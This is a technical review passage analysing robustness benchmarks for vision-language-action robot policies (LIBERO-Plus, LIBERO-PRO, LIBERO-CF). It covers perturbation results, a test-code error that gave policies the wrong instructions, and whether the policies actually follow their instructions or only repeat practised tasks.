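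The results for reworded instructions also differ between the suites. In the final benchmark, which leaves out the easiest variants, OpenVLA-OFT scored 80.5% on Spatial, 99.0% on Object, 87.0% on Long and 53.2% on Goal. OFT_m shows the same pattern, with 47.6% on Goal and at least 88% on the other three. So rewording did substantial harm in the one suite where the policy could not work out the task from the scene. The keyword explanation is still plausible for Goal, since a policy that had tied each movement to particular words would fail without them.

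Together, the results suggest that these policies use the instruction where the training data make it necessary and otherwise rely on the scene. The small average drop under rewording comes largely from suites where the policies had little need for the instruction.

### Two changes at once

A robot in a new home faces a new camera view, new lighting and new surfaces all at once. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts for each single change and each pair. They left out changes to the language instructions because they considered those scores misleading.

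Their measure, the *compositionality gap*, uses four success rates: s₀₀ with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ with one change each, and s₁₁ with both. Imagine running the four conditions equally often and keeping only the successful rollouts. If S is the sum of the four rates, a share s₁₁/S of the successes has both changes. The first change is present in a share (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S and the second in a share (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among the successes, which is the share with both minus the product of the two separate shares:

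Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] · [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S] = (s₀₀·s₁₁ − s₁₀·s₀₁)/S².

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of rollouts with a changed camera, 85.75% with a changed background, and 37.7% with both. Adding the unperturbed rate of 97.1% from the main results gives S = 277.85. The camera change is present in 34.2% of the successes, the background change in 44.4%, and both in 13.6%. The gap is 0.136 − 0.342 × 0.444, or about −0.016.

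In the simplified formula, the gap is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀·s₀₁/s₀₀, meaning each change multiplies the success rate by the same factor whether or not the other is present. Here the multiplicative prediction is 50.6%, and the policy scored 13 points lower. With the same unperturbed rate, the success rates for all 15 pairs are below their multiplicative predictions. The difference is statistically significant for 12 of them by the team's own test.

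The project page, *LIBERO plus*, attributes the negative gaps to degradation being "multiplicative rather than additive". This is wrong because exactly multiplicative losses give a gap of zero, while additive losses give a negative one. With a changed camera and noisy images, for instance, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 36.7% of rollouts, whereas multiplicative losses would predict 42.2% and additive losses 31.7%. The gap is negative even though the two changes together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

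The sign of the gap can also mislead when a policy is very fragile. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally and 5% of the time with either change or with both. The gap is then about +0.04. Fei and colleagues interpret a positive gap as evidence that the model can handle both changes together, but this policy fails 19 times in 20 when both are present. Reporting s₁₁ next to the multiplicative prediction would avoid this problem. It would also show that a robot facing several changes will usually do worse than its single-change scores suggest. With a new camera position and a new starting pose, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 19% of the time.

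### Failing to see, failing to reach and pursuing the wrong goal

Success drops sharply when the camera or the robot's starting pose changes, but this is weak evidence about whether a policy is pursuing the right goal. A policy may correctly target the soup and still reach for the wrong place because the picture has shifted. In Fei and colleagues' failure examples, a moved camera leads the arm to the wrong spot near the target, and a new starting pose leads to errors in the arm's path and final position. Neither failure resembles the one in the replaced-goal test, where the robot successfully picked up the wrong object.

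A new starting pose could still reveal that a policy has memorized a trajectory. The policies' actions are mostly small displacements, so an arm that repeats the familiar sequence from a shifted start should miss by roughly the same shift. If the arm instead aims at the object but controls its joints poorly, its misses should be less regular. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, but measuring the final error would help.

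The two weaknesses also occur separately. Xu and colleagues report that X-VLA scored 89.7% with changed starting poses and 23.4% with changed cameras. In the first set of tests, π0-fast showed the reverse pattern, scoring 24.8% with changed starting poses and 66.4% with changed cameras. If a single failure to understand the task caused both drops, a policy's two scores would be unlikely to differ this much.

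The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* adds a small test in which a real robot picks up cookies. The success rate was 66.7% without changes and between 26.7% and 46.7% with them. Rewording the instruction lowered success the least, and a new background lowered it as much as a moved camera did. In simulation, a new background had the smallest average effect. The published rates are consistent with 15 trials per condition, so the ranking of the changes on the real robot is uncertain.

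### The benchmark in 2026

Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They generated 14,000 variants and removed those that all or most of several baseline models had solved, leaving 10,030. Scores on this final benchmark therefore don't exactly match the table above. They also graded each variant's difficulty by how many of four models solved it, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none).

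LIBERO-Plus also comes with more than 20,000 training demonstrations, made by replaying the original LIBERO actions in altered environments and keeping the successful episodes. A policy trained on them therefore learns to produce familiar movements despite new images or wordings. The set contains no displaced targets or new starting poses. Its camera angles differ from those in the test by only 5°, so the camera changes are no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on it.

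*MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two kinds of training separate. Its model stores information from earlier in the task and predicts how the scene will develop.

| Success rate, % | Camera | Robot start | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT_m, original LIBERO only | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 67.9 |
| OFT_m, with LIBERO-Plus data | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| MemoryVLA++, original LIBERO only | 36.4 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 73.1 |
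| MemoryVLA++, with LIBERO-Plus data | 96.8 | 49.7 | 71.0 | 82.7 |

The higher totals come mainly from the camera tests. For MemoryVLA++, the added data lowered success with new starting poses by 19 points and with reworded instructions by 18. The drop with new poses may have occurred because every added demonstration begins from the usual pose. The drop with reworded instructions is harder to explain, since the added data include them.

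Total scores have also risen among models fine-tuned only on the original LIBERO tasks. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% overall and 53.3% at level 5, so at least half of the level-5 variants, which all four grading models failed, are solvable. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, and *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5%, about the same as MemoryVLA++ with the benchmark's own training data. Starting poses are still difficult for some models. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), changing the starting pose lowered the score of a model trained only on LIBERO by 36.5 points, more than any other change did.

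Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) report the highest of these totals, 89.6%, in *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report*. They describe the test as zero-shot, meaning without training on the benchmark, but do not say which LIBERO data they used for fine-tuning. They also list π0.5 at 85.7% and π0 at 69.4%, while Fei and colleagues measured 53.6% for π0. Most of the difference between the two π0 scores comes from the camera and starting-pose tests, so the scores probably describe different checkpoints.

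Small differences between totals also mean little because each variant normally gets one rollout, and *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a sample of only 1,506 variants.

The totals also leave out the replaced-goal test, so a model could lead the rankings and still pick up the soup when asked for butter. *ELMO* (2026) reports that its model beat comparable methods by 9.6 points on LIBERO-Plus and by much more on Blocks, a benchmark designed so that policies cannot infer the task from the scene. On Blocks, the model succeeded in 38.6% of rollouts, while every baseline stayed below 5%.

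## LIBERO-PRO: moved objects, new goals and an error in the test code

Few of the tests in LIBERO-Plus require the robot to do anything it has not practiced. LIBERO-PRO, another extension of LIBERO, includes many that do, because it swaps the positions of objects and gives the robot new goals. Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) and reported that policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0%. They concluded that the policies had memorized movements and layouts. Later tests support the result for moved objects, but the result for new goals is unreliable because the released test code gave the policy the old instruction and then scored it on the new goal.

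### Five changes to each task

LIBERO-PRO uses the same four suites of ten tasks as LIBERO-Plus and makes five kinds of change:

| Change | What varies | Kind of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Color, texture and size of objects | Mostly nuisance |
| Wording | Synonyms, such as "grab" for "pick up" | Nuisance |
| Environment | The table and its surroundings | Nuisance |
| Position | Objects exchange places | Counterfactual |
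| Task | A new target or action, with a new success predicate | Counterfactual |

Zhou and his co-authors tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 rollouts per task, or 500 for each combination of suite and change. OpenVLA had a separate checkpoint for each suite, while π0 and π0.5 each had one for all four. The model they call OpenVLA is probably the later OpenVLA-OFT. In the description of the released code, *LIBERO-Pro* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model runs on OpenVLA-OFT's software, and its 97% success rate on unchanged tasks is far above the 76.5% that the LIBERO-Plus team measured for the original OpenVLA.

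The published scores, averaged here over the four suites, were:

| Success rate, % | Unchanged | Appearance | Wording | Environment | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97 | 93 | 97 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 53 | 21 | 1 |

The fall to 0% therefore applies to two of the policies under two of the changes. When objects were moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts on the Goal suite, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long.

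These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. On Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four tasks and never on the other six. On Object, it always put the barbecue sauce in the basket, succeeded with the butter in 54% of rollouts and the ketchup in 20%, and always failed on the other seven tasks. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded with the moved barbecue sauce, so repeating the practiced movement was evidently not enough for that task. π0.5 seems able to find some moved objects but not others.

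The benchmark's leaderboard ranks models by their average over all the tests, which hides the difference between their results on nuisance changes and on counterfactual ones. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA has an overall score of 0.52 without solving a single position or task test. π0.5 scores only slightly higher, at 0.53.

### Salad dressing, soup and random letters

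Zhou and his co-authors also tried unusual changes to one task, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they put alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. They do not say how many rollouts they ran or which policy they used.

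With the salad dressing missing, no action can satisfy the instruction, and LIBERO has no demonstrations of what to do when an object is missing. Both kinds of lookup would send the arm to the familiar place. But a policy that normally locates its target might also reach for the most likely object when it finds no match, so picking up the soup doesn't rule out grounding. Grasping at nothing is harder to explain if the policy checks where its target is. However, the figure that the revised paper of May 2026 cites for grasping at nothing has a caption about the soup instead.

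The random-letter result suggests that the scene alone determined the task, which would agree with the blank-instruction test in LIBERO-Plus. But the revised paper also says that models have "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing", and a policy that ignores its instruction cannot be sensitive to its wording. Both statements could be true if they describe different suites, since only the instruction distinguishes the Goal tasks from one another.

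In every suite, however, changing the wording has little effect on the published scores. All but one are within three points of the score on unchanged tasks. The exception is π0 on Object, which appears to fall from 98% to 90%. But the ten task scores listed for it average 97%, so the 90% is probably a misprint.

### How the policy got the wrong instruction

Chen and colleagues describe the error in an appendix to their own experiments. The following example, in which the goal changes from soup to butter, shows how it works:

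1. Each task has a definition file that lists the objects, their starting places, the goal and the instruction. The file's name also spells out the instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket".
2. To create the new task, LIBERO-PRO writes a new version of the file with butter in the goal and in the instruction. The file name still mentions the soup.
3. During the test, the simulator takes the goal from inside the file, so the success predicate checks for butter in the basket.
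4. The test code takes the instruction from the file name, so the policy receives a request for soup.

A robot that follows this instruction perfectly puts the soup in the basket and fails the test. A grounded policy, a scene-keyed lookup and an instruction-keyed lookup would all do the same, so a score of zero does not distinguish between them. The error has the opposite effect in the wording tests, where the policy receives the original wording in the original scene and so repeats the ordinary LIBERO test.

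The benchmark's maintainers acknowledged the problem in their code repository and recommended reading the instruction from inside the file. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which source each leaderboard entry had used. They cite a re-evaluation posted in the same repository, in which π0.5 scored 0.54 in total with instructions taken from file names, close to the leaderboard's 0.53.

The published task scores contain another clue. On the Long suite, π0 scores exactly the same with the original and new wording on nine of the ten tasks, including one with a 22% success rate. Over 50 rollouts, even a harmless paraphrase would normally change a few outcomes. The scores match less closely on Spatial and Object, so this evidence is only suggestive.

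The same error could have affected the test with random letters. If the team typed the letters into the definition file and ran the released code, the policy received the normal instruction, and picking up the salad dressing was the correct response. The paper does not say how the team entered the letters.

LIBERO-Plus has a similar problem. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that the benchmark's released test code adds the perturbation settings to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 variants, so a test of a new camera position may also include a garbled instruction.

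### New goals and paraphrases, retested

Chen and his co-authors corrected the code and tested the official checkpoints of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, with 500 rollouts per score.

| Success rate, % | Unchanged | Wording | Appearance | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
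| π0.5, Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Spatial | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Object | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Goal | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Long | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

π0.5 succeeds in 26% of the new tasks, averaged over the suites, compared with about 1% in the original results. The re-evaluation in the repository also gave 26%, with similar scores for each suite.

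That re-evaluation lets us compare the same π0.5 checkpoint with the old instructions, which it received by mistake, and the new ones. It succeeded in 4% of new tasks with the old instructions and 26% with the new ones. The scenes and goals were the same, so the instructions must have affected what the robot did. A policy that looked up a memorized movement from the scene alone would have behaved identically in both cases. The result contradicts the claim that π0.5 disregards its instructions, but it doesn't show that the policy is grounded. LIBERO-PRO builds its new tasks from objects and actions in the training data, so a policy that looked up movements by instruction could also improve if a new instruction retrieved a suitable familiar movement.

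Even with the right instructions, both policies did much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. To check that the Object tasks were possible, Chen and his co-authors wrote a simple program that gets the target's name from the instruction and its exact position from the simulator, then moves the target. This program succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. So neither an impossible test nor another undelivered instruction can be the main reason for π0.5's failures on Object. Chen and his co-authors report no such check for the other suites.

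The 11.0% success rate is low even compared with guessing. Chen and his co-authors count 50 cases in the Object suite in which the scene for one task contains the target of another, an average of five alternative targets per scene. A robot that picked at random from the correct target and five alternatives, and never dropped the object, would succeed about 17% of the time. Both policies scored lower, which suggests that they tended to pick particular wrong objects. This agrees with the replaced-goal test in LIBERO-Plus. Chen and his co-authors also labeled 381 rollouts by what the robot did, and most showed familiar behavior.

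Paraphrases had little effect once they reached the policies. The largest drop was 4.8 points, for GR00T-N1.7 on Spatial. The claim of severe sensitivity is wrong for these two policies and these paraphrases, but it may still hold for harder paraphrases, such as the more indirect rewordings in LIBERO-Plus.

The instruction error doesn't explain every discrepancy. The appearance tests keep the old instruction, so the instruction taken from the file name is correct. Yet for π0.5 on Long with changed objects, Zhou and his co-authors reported 92%, while Chen and his co-authors measured 66.8%. The published descriptions don't explain the difference. Some of the drop may be unrelated to recognizing objects, because a change in size can require a different grasp.

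### Changed environments

The environment scores are the hardest to check. Chen and his co-authors left out the environment test because the public release does not include the necessary scene assets. Singh and Kanjilal generated replacement scenes with the benchmark's own code, but tested only their own policies in them.

The released code also doesn't seem to produce the scenes behind the published scores. It moves each task to a living-room table, where five of the ten Long tasks already take place, so those five should stay the same. But in the published results, changing the environment lowered π0.5's success by at least 24 points on eight of the ten Long tasks, including at least three that should not have changed.

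One possible reason is that, according to the code's description, replacing the environment sometimes makes objects on the table move randomly, for unknown reasons, although one particular table works. If objects moved during the published tests, some failures that seem to result from new surroundings may have resulted from new positions. OpenVLA's scores, 98% on Goal and 0% on Object, are hard to interpret without the original scenes.

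### Moved objects

The error has no effect in the position tests, because the instruction stays the same and the policy still gets the right words from the file name. The corrected scores for π0.5 are close to the original ones on three suites. On Spatial, Chen and his co-authors measured 46.6% instead of 20% and don't explain why. GR00T-N1.7 scored at most 2.2% on any suite. Moving the objects therefore does cause a large drop, though π0.5 does not fall to zero.

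Singh and Kanjilal's small policy, RageVLA, showed that these tests can be passed, succeeding in 94% of them on Object and in 36% to 53% on the other suites. Its training included scenes with objects placed all over the table, so a swapped layout was much less new to it. It also receives a list of object positions from a separate vision network. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in this list but left the camera images unchanged, success in the original Object scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy therefore used the listed positions even in scenes where a memorized movement might have worked.

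LIBERO-PRO has a second position test, which moves only the target object and only in the Object suite. Zhou and his co-authors report that OpenVLA and π0 drop to zero once the target moves more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 keeps some success up to about 0.4. They do not define the unit. From the scene files, Singh and Kanjilal found that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so these limits are about 14 cm and 28 cm. They also ran π0.5 themselves, with 200 rollouts at each distance:

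| π0.5 success rate, % | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm | 35 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved along the x axis | 91.0 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Moved along the y axis | 92.0 | 61.0 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 0 |

Zhou and his co-authors say that even small shifts send the arm to the old location. These results contradict that for π0.5, which usually succeeded after a 7 cm shift. Some of the largest shifts make the task impossible. At 35 cm along the x axis, the target is out of reach in five of the ten tasks. At 35 cm along the y axis, the basket is off the table in four tasks, and the file for a fifth does not load. But π0.5 also failed in every rollout that was possible at that distance.

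Success after a small shift is weaker evidence of grounding than success after a swap. The benchmark removes any object that would overlap the target's new position, and nothing takes the target's old place. An arm that moves to the familiar area and then reaches for whatever object is nearby could therefore succeed without identifying the target. After a swap, the same behavior leads to the wrong object. In Singh and Kanjilal's runs, π0.5 succeeded in about 60% of rollouts after a 14 cm shift and 19.5% after a swap. The swaps also cover different distances, so the other object may not explain the whole gap.

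In a separate study, *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report more extreme memorization. OpenVLA succeeded only when the target was at one of two positions from its training, and even then no more than half the time. They attribute this to the arm choosing between the two positions at random, without using the camera image to locate the target. Such a choice would limit success to half the time on average, however well the robot grasped.

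The policy had learned two movements and apparently could not use the scene to choose between them, so it was not simply looking up one movement per instruction. OpenVLA does not always behave this way. After training on much more varied data, it succeeded with moved objects in about half of the BridgeV2-★ trials.

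## Different instructions, or none, in a familiar scene

A tester can find out what an instruction contributes by changing it while keeping a practiced scene the same. LIBERO-CF, which Fang and colleagues released in February 2026, keeps LIBERO's layouts but gives the policy a different request that the scene allows. A companion experiment gives the policy no request. π0.5 often completes the practiced task in both cases, but only the changed request can show that a policy disregards its instruction.

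### Deleting the instruction

Fang and colleagues ran three official LIBERO checkpoints on the ordinary tasks with the instruction removed. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on all four LIBERO suites without any instructions.

| Success rate, % | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction deleted | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
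| π0, instruction deleted | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| π0.5, instruction deleted | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
| Model trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 71.4 |

With instructions, the three checkpoints and the ordinary version of Lian's model all average at least 94%. Without them, three of the four rows are almost exactly at 10% on Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. A policy that always performed the same task would be expected to score 10%. The blank-instruction test in LIBERO-Plus had already suggested that the scene alone is enough to identify the task in some of the other suites.

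π0's low scores are harder to interpret. No training example has a blank instruction, so deleting the words may disrupt the network even when the picture shows what to do. The model trained without instructions doesn't have this problem. It shows that the images in Spatial, Object and Long nearly determine the task, so π0's failures there must reflect how it handles missing text.

Lian and colleagues found the same pattern on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Over 24 tasks with 50 rollouts each, their model succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them, a gap of less than two standard errors. Because a model can do this well without language, success on the benchmark is very weak evidence of instruction following.

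The result is less extreme with more varied data. On a mixture of BridgeData V2 and the RT-1 demonstrations, the model reached a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the loss without instructions is about 60% higher, so the instructions did carry information. The model without instructions failed almost every rollout in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data. Lian and colleagues attribute this to visual cues that stopped working in new surroundings, though a model without instructions also has to guess the task.

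Scores for the same model also vary between teams. On Object with a blank instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 56.6% of rollouts for Fang and colleagues but 31.6% for Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Differences in checkpoints or software could explain the gap. Some software changes the instruction a model receives. One widely used package replaces a blank instruction with "Perform the task" for NVIDIA's GR00T.

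### A different request

High success without an instruction shows that the scene contains enough information to choose the task. The policy may still follow an instruction to do something else in that scene.

LIBERO-CF tests such requests in four suites. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks whose targets were only background objects in the original tasks, and CF-Object has 10 that name a different object. CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 with objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each task gets 50 rollouts. Fang and colleagues score every rollout on both the requested task and the practiced one, so they can tell whether a robot that failed the request did the practiced task instead.

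| Average over the suites, % | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of rollouts and the old one in 60.9%. Its failures were therefore mostly competent performances of the wrong task. π0 shows why the blank-instruction test cannot replace this one. It averaged only 18.5% without instructions, which might suggest that it relies little on the scene, yet it completed the old task in 45.0% of rollouts when asked for something else.

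The first column is the grounding rate, a generous measure because a gripper can touch both objects in one rollout. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of rollouts and the old target in 37.1%, so some rollouts touched both. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues reran three of the suites and counted only the first object the gripper closed on. By that measure, π0.5 averaged 17.7%, compared with about 24% on the same suites under Fang's rule.

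Other teams have found the same tendency. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions in LIBERO-Object scenes to request other visible objects. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop. The robot still went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of rollouts. In six real scenes, π0.5 completed the original task in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. Yet simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activations could identify the requested object accurately, which shows that the instruction had reached the network even though it didn't control the arm.

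### The same policy can obey in one suite and not in another

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compared swapped and unreadable instructions from the same start states. In the Goal scene, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 were given the instruction for a different Goal task, and each completed that task in 97% of rollouts. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, they defaulted to a single task.

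On Object, OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction, completing the scene's usual task in at least 97% of rollouts whether the instruction was unreadable or named another object. π0.5 completed the usual task in 62% to 72% of rollouts with unreadable instructions. When asked for another object, it completed the usual task in 30% of rollouts, the requested task in 28% and neither in 42%. If π0.5 had ignored the words, it would have kept doing the usual task about two-thirds of the time.

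A policy can use the words of an instruction without finding the object they name. In Zhang and colleagues' test with three possible destinations, OpenVLA-OFT went to the old target's location in all 100 rollouts, as it would if it chose its motion from the scene alone. π0.5 went to the requested object's usual place in 157 of 200 rollouts and to the old target's location in 36. It closed on the requested object itself in only two.

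This makes the score for completing the old task harder to interpret. LIBERO-Object always puts the target in one of two places, so a policy that uses the instruction only to look up the target's usual place may pick up the old target just because the requested object has the same usual place. If the requested object is in its usual place, the same policy succeeds. Differences in the mix of requests may therefore explain why π0.5 completed the old Object task in 30% of Xie and Alanwar's rollouts but 66.8% of Fang's.

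Jiang and colleagues report another result that fits an instruction-keyed lookup. When they replaced the object names in Goal instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5% of rollouts. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced success to 11.7%. The remaining verbs and prepositions in the noun-replaced instructions identify many of the ten tasks, but a grounded policy couldn't determine from them which object to look for.

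Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the reverse experiment, keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a small policy on short motions such as moving up or down. It moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the matching image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from the opposite motion, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The image could outweigh the instruction even when the instruction stated the direction. However, the mismatched images may also have conflicted with the robot's joint readings, which stayed the same.

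### Removing the old target

A policy might do the old task because the old target attracts it, or because it cannot do the new task at all. To distinguish between these explanations, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions.

| CF-Spatial, % | Touched requested object: old target present | Touched requested object: old target removed | Completed task: old target present | Completed task: old target removed |
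|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

With the old target gone, average success doubled from 20% to 40%. π0.5's success rate rose by 30 points, so it could have done the requested task in many of the rollouts it originally failed. Inability still explains some failures, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, which touched the requested object in less than a third of rollouts even without its old target there.

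The test doesn't show exactly how the old target interfered. The policy may have moved the gripper directly toward it, or may have used it as one of the features for recognizing the scene. Removing any object also leaves fewer things to touch by accident. Removing an unrelated object instead of the old target would help separate these effects.

Fang and colleagues also saw this interference on a real robot. In each scene, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative task. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and the main task was to pick up the middle one. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. It also often continued a practiced sequence after it should have stopped. When told only to put an apple on a tray, it frequently added the banana that had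 followed in training.

### Instructions that give the robot nothing to do

A robot with no usable instruction should presumably wait. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested in October whether six checkpoints would do so in the LIBERO-Goal scene. They used the same 200 start states for every instruction and checked after each step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. A robot counted as waiting only if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of its starting point.

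With an empty instruction, no checkpoint waited in any rollout. "Do something" and "xxx" gave the same result.

| Empty instruction, % of rollouts | Completed the start state's usual task | Completed any of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.0 | 94.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang's team | 6.5 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 5.0 | 56.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 2.5 | 30.5 |
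| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Without instructions, π0.5 had a success rate of only about 10% on Goal, but the second column shows that it completed some task in nearly every rollout. In 119 of the 200 rollouts, it put the bowl on the plate. The official GR00T checkpoint more often put the bowl on top of the cabinet, so the default task depends on the checkpoint as well as the scene. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but it touched the stove first in 198 rollouts.

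When Jang and colleagues asked the two GR00T checkpoints for another of the ten tasks, the checkpoints completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of rollouts. With an empty instruction, they completed the same tasks in only 3.0% and 5.0%. When told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the robots never waited, and they completed one of the ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of rollouts. The team also tried instructions naming absent objects on its own GR00T checkpoint, which completed an ordinary task in 63.5% of rollouts.

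For these two checkpoints, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it moved. The result does not establish grounding, because every successful request was a practiced instruction in its usual layout, and a policy that only looked up a stored behavior for each instruction could also complete it. Jang and colleagues attribute the constant movement to training. Every demonstration begins with a task and ends when it is done, and some teams delete the moments when the robot is still, so the policies had no examples of waiting.

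The team tried three ways to make the robot wait. The simplest, adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, never worked. In three checkpoints it increased the number of unwanted tasks completed, and it cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

Another method puts a gate outside the policy. At the start of a rollout, the software computes one action chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty one, using the same random noise. If the two chunks are nearly identical, the software holds the arm still. The threshold is based on how much the policy's actions vary when only the noise changes. The gate worked well for five checkpoints, but for π0.5 it blocked 22.0% of valid instructions and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" rollouts.

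In a final experiment, researchers fine-tuned GR00T after replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and changing the target action in those cases to holding still. The three resulting checkpoints never completed a task in 1,800 rollouts with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions. But the arm often drifted more than 5 cm, at a rate that depended heavily on the training seed. Requests for absent objects still triggered an ordinary task in 66% to 70% of rollouts. The policies had learned to recognize text that didn't look like a command, but not commands that were impossible in the scene.

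### Amplifying the effect of the words

If an instruction pushes the arm in the right direction but too weakly, strengthening that push should help. Fang and colleagues tested this explanation with *counterfactual action guidance*, which combines two predictions for the same image:

a = a₀ + ω·(aₗ − a₀).

Here aₗ is the action chunk predicted with the instruction, a₀ is the chunk predicted without it, and ω sets the strength. When ω = 1, the result is the ordinary policy's output. Suppose that without an instruction the gripper would move 2 cm left toward the old target, and that the new instruction reduces this to 1 cm. The guided movement is then 0.5 cm to the left with ω = 1.5 and 1 cm to the right with ω = 3. If the instruction doesn't change the prediction, the term in brackets is zero and no value of ω helps.

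In the training-free version, a₀ comes from the same policy with its instruction deleted, while in the other version it comes from a separate model trained without language. Fang and colleagues used ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the other policies.

| LIBERO-CF success, % | Requested task: no guidance | Requested: training-free | Requested: separate model | Old task: no guidance | Old: training-free | Old: separate model |
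|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 31.1 |

The results for π0.5 partly support the explanation. With the separate model, π0.5's grounding rate also rose from 30.8% to 46.3%, so the instruction had been pushing some rollouts toward the right object. But success fell by 24.7 points on the old task and rose by only 8.5 points on the requested one. For π0, guidance suppressed the old task but hardly increased success on the new one. Disrupting a practiced behavior is evidently easier than replacing it, and guidance cannot supply a skill that the policy lacks.

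On the real robot, guidance with a separate model raised the average grounding rate by 9.4 points and the success rate by 17.2 points. It helped less with the three cups. When asked for the left cup, the robot still reached for the middle one in 7 of 10 trials.

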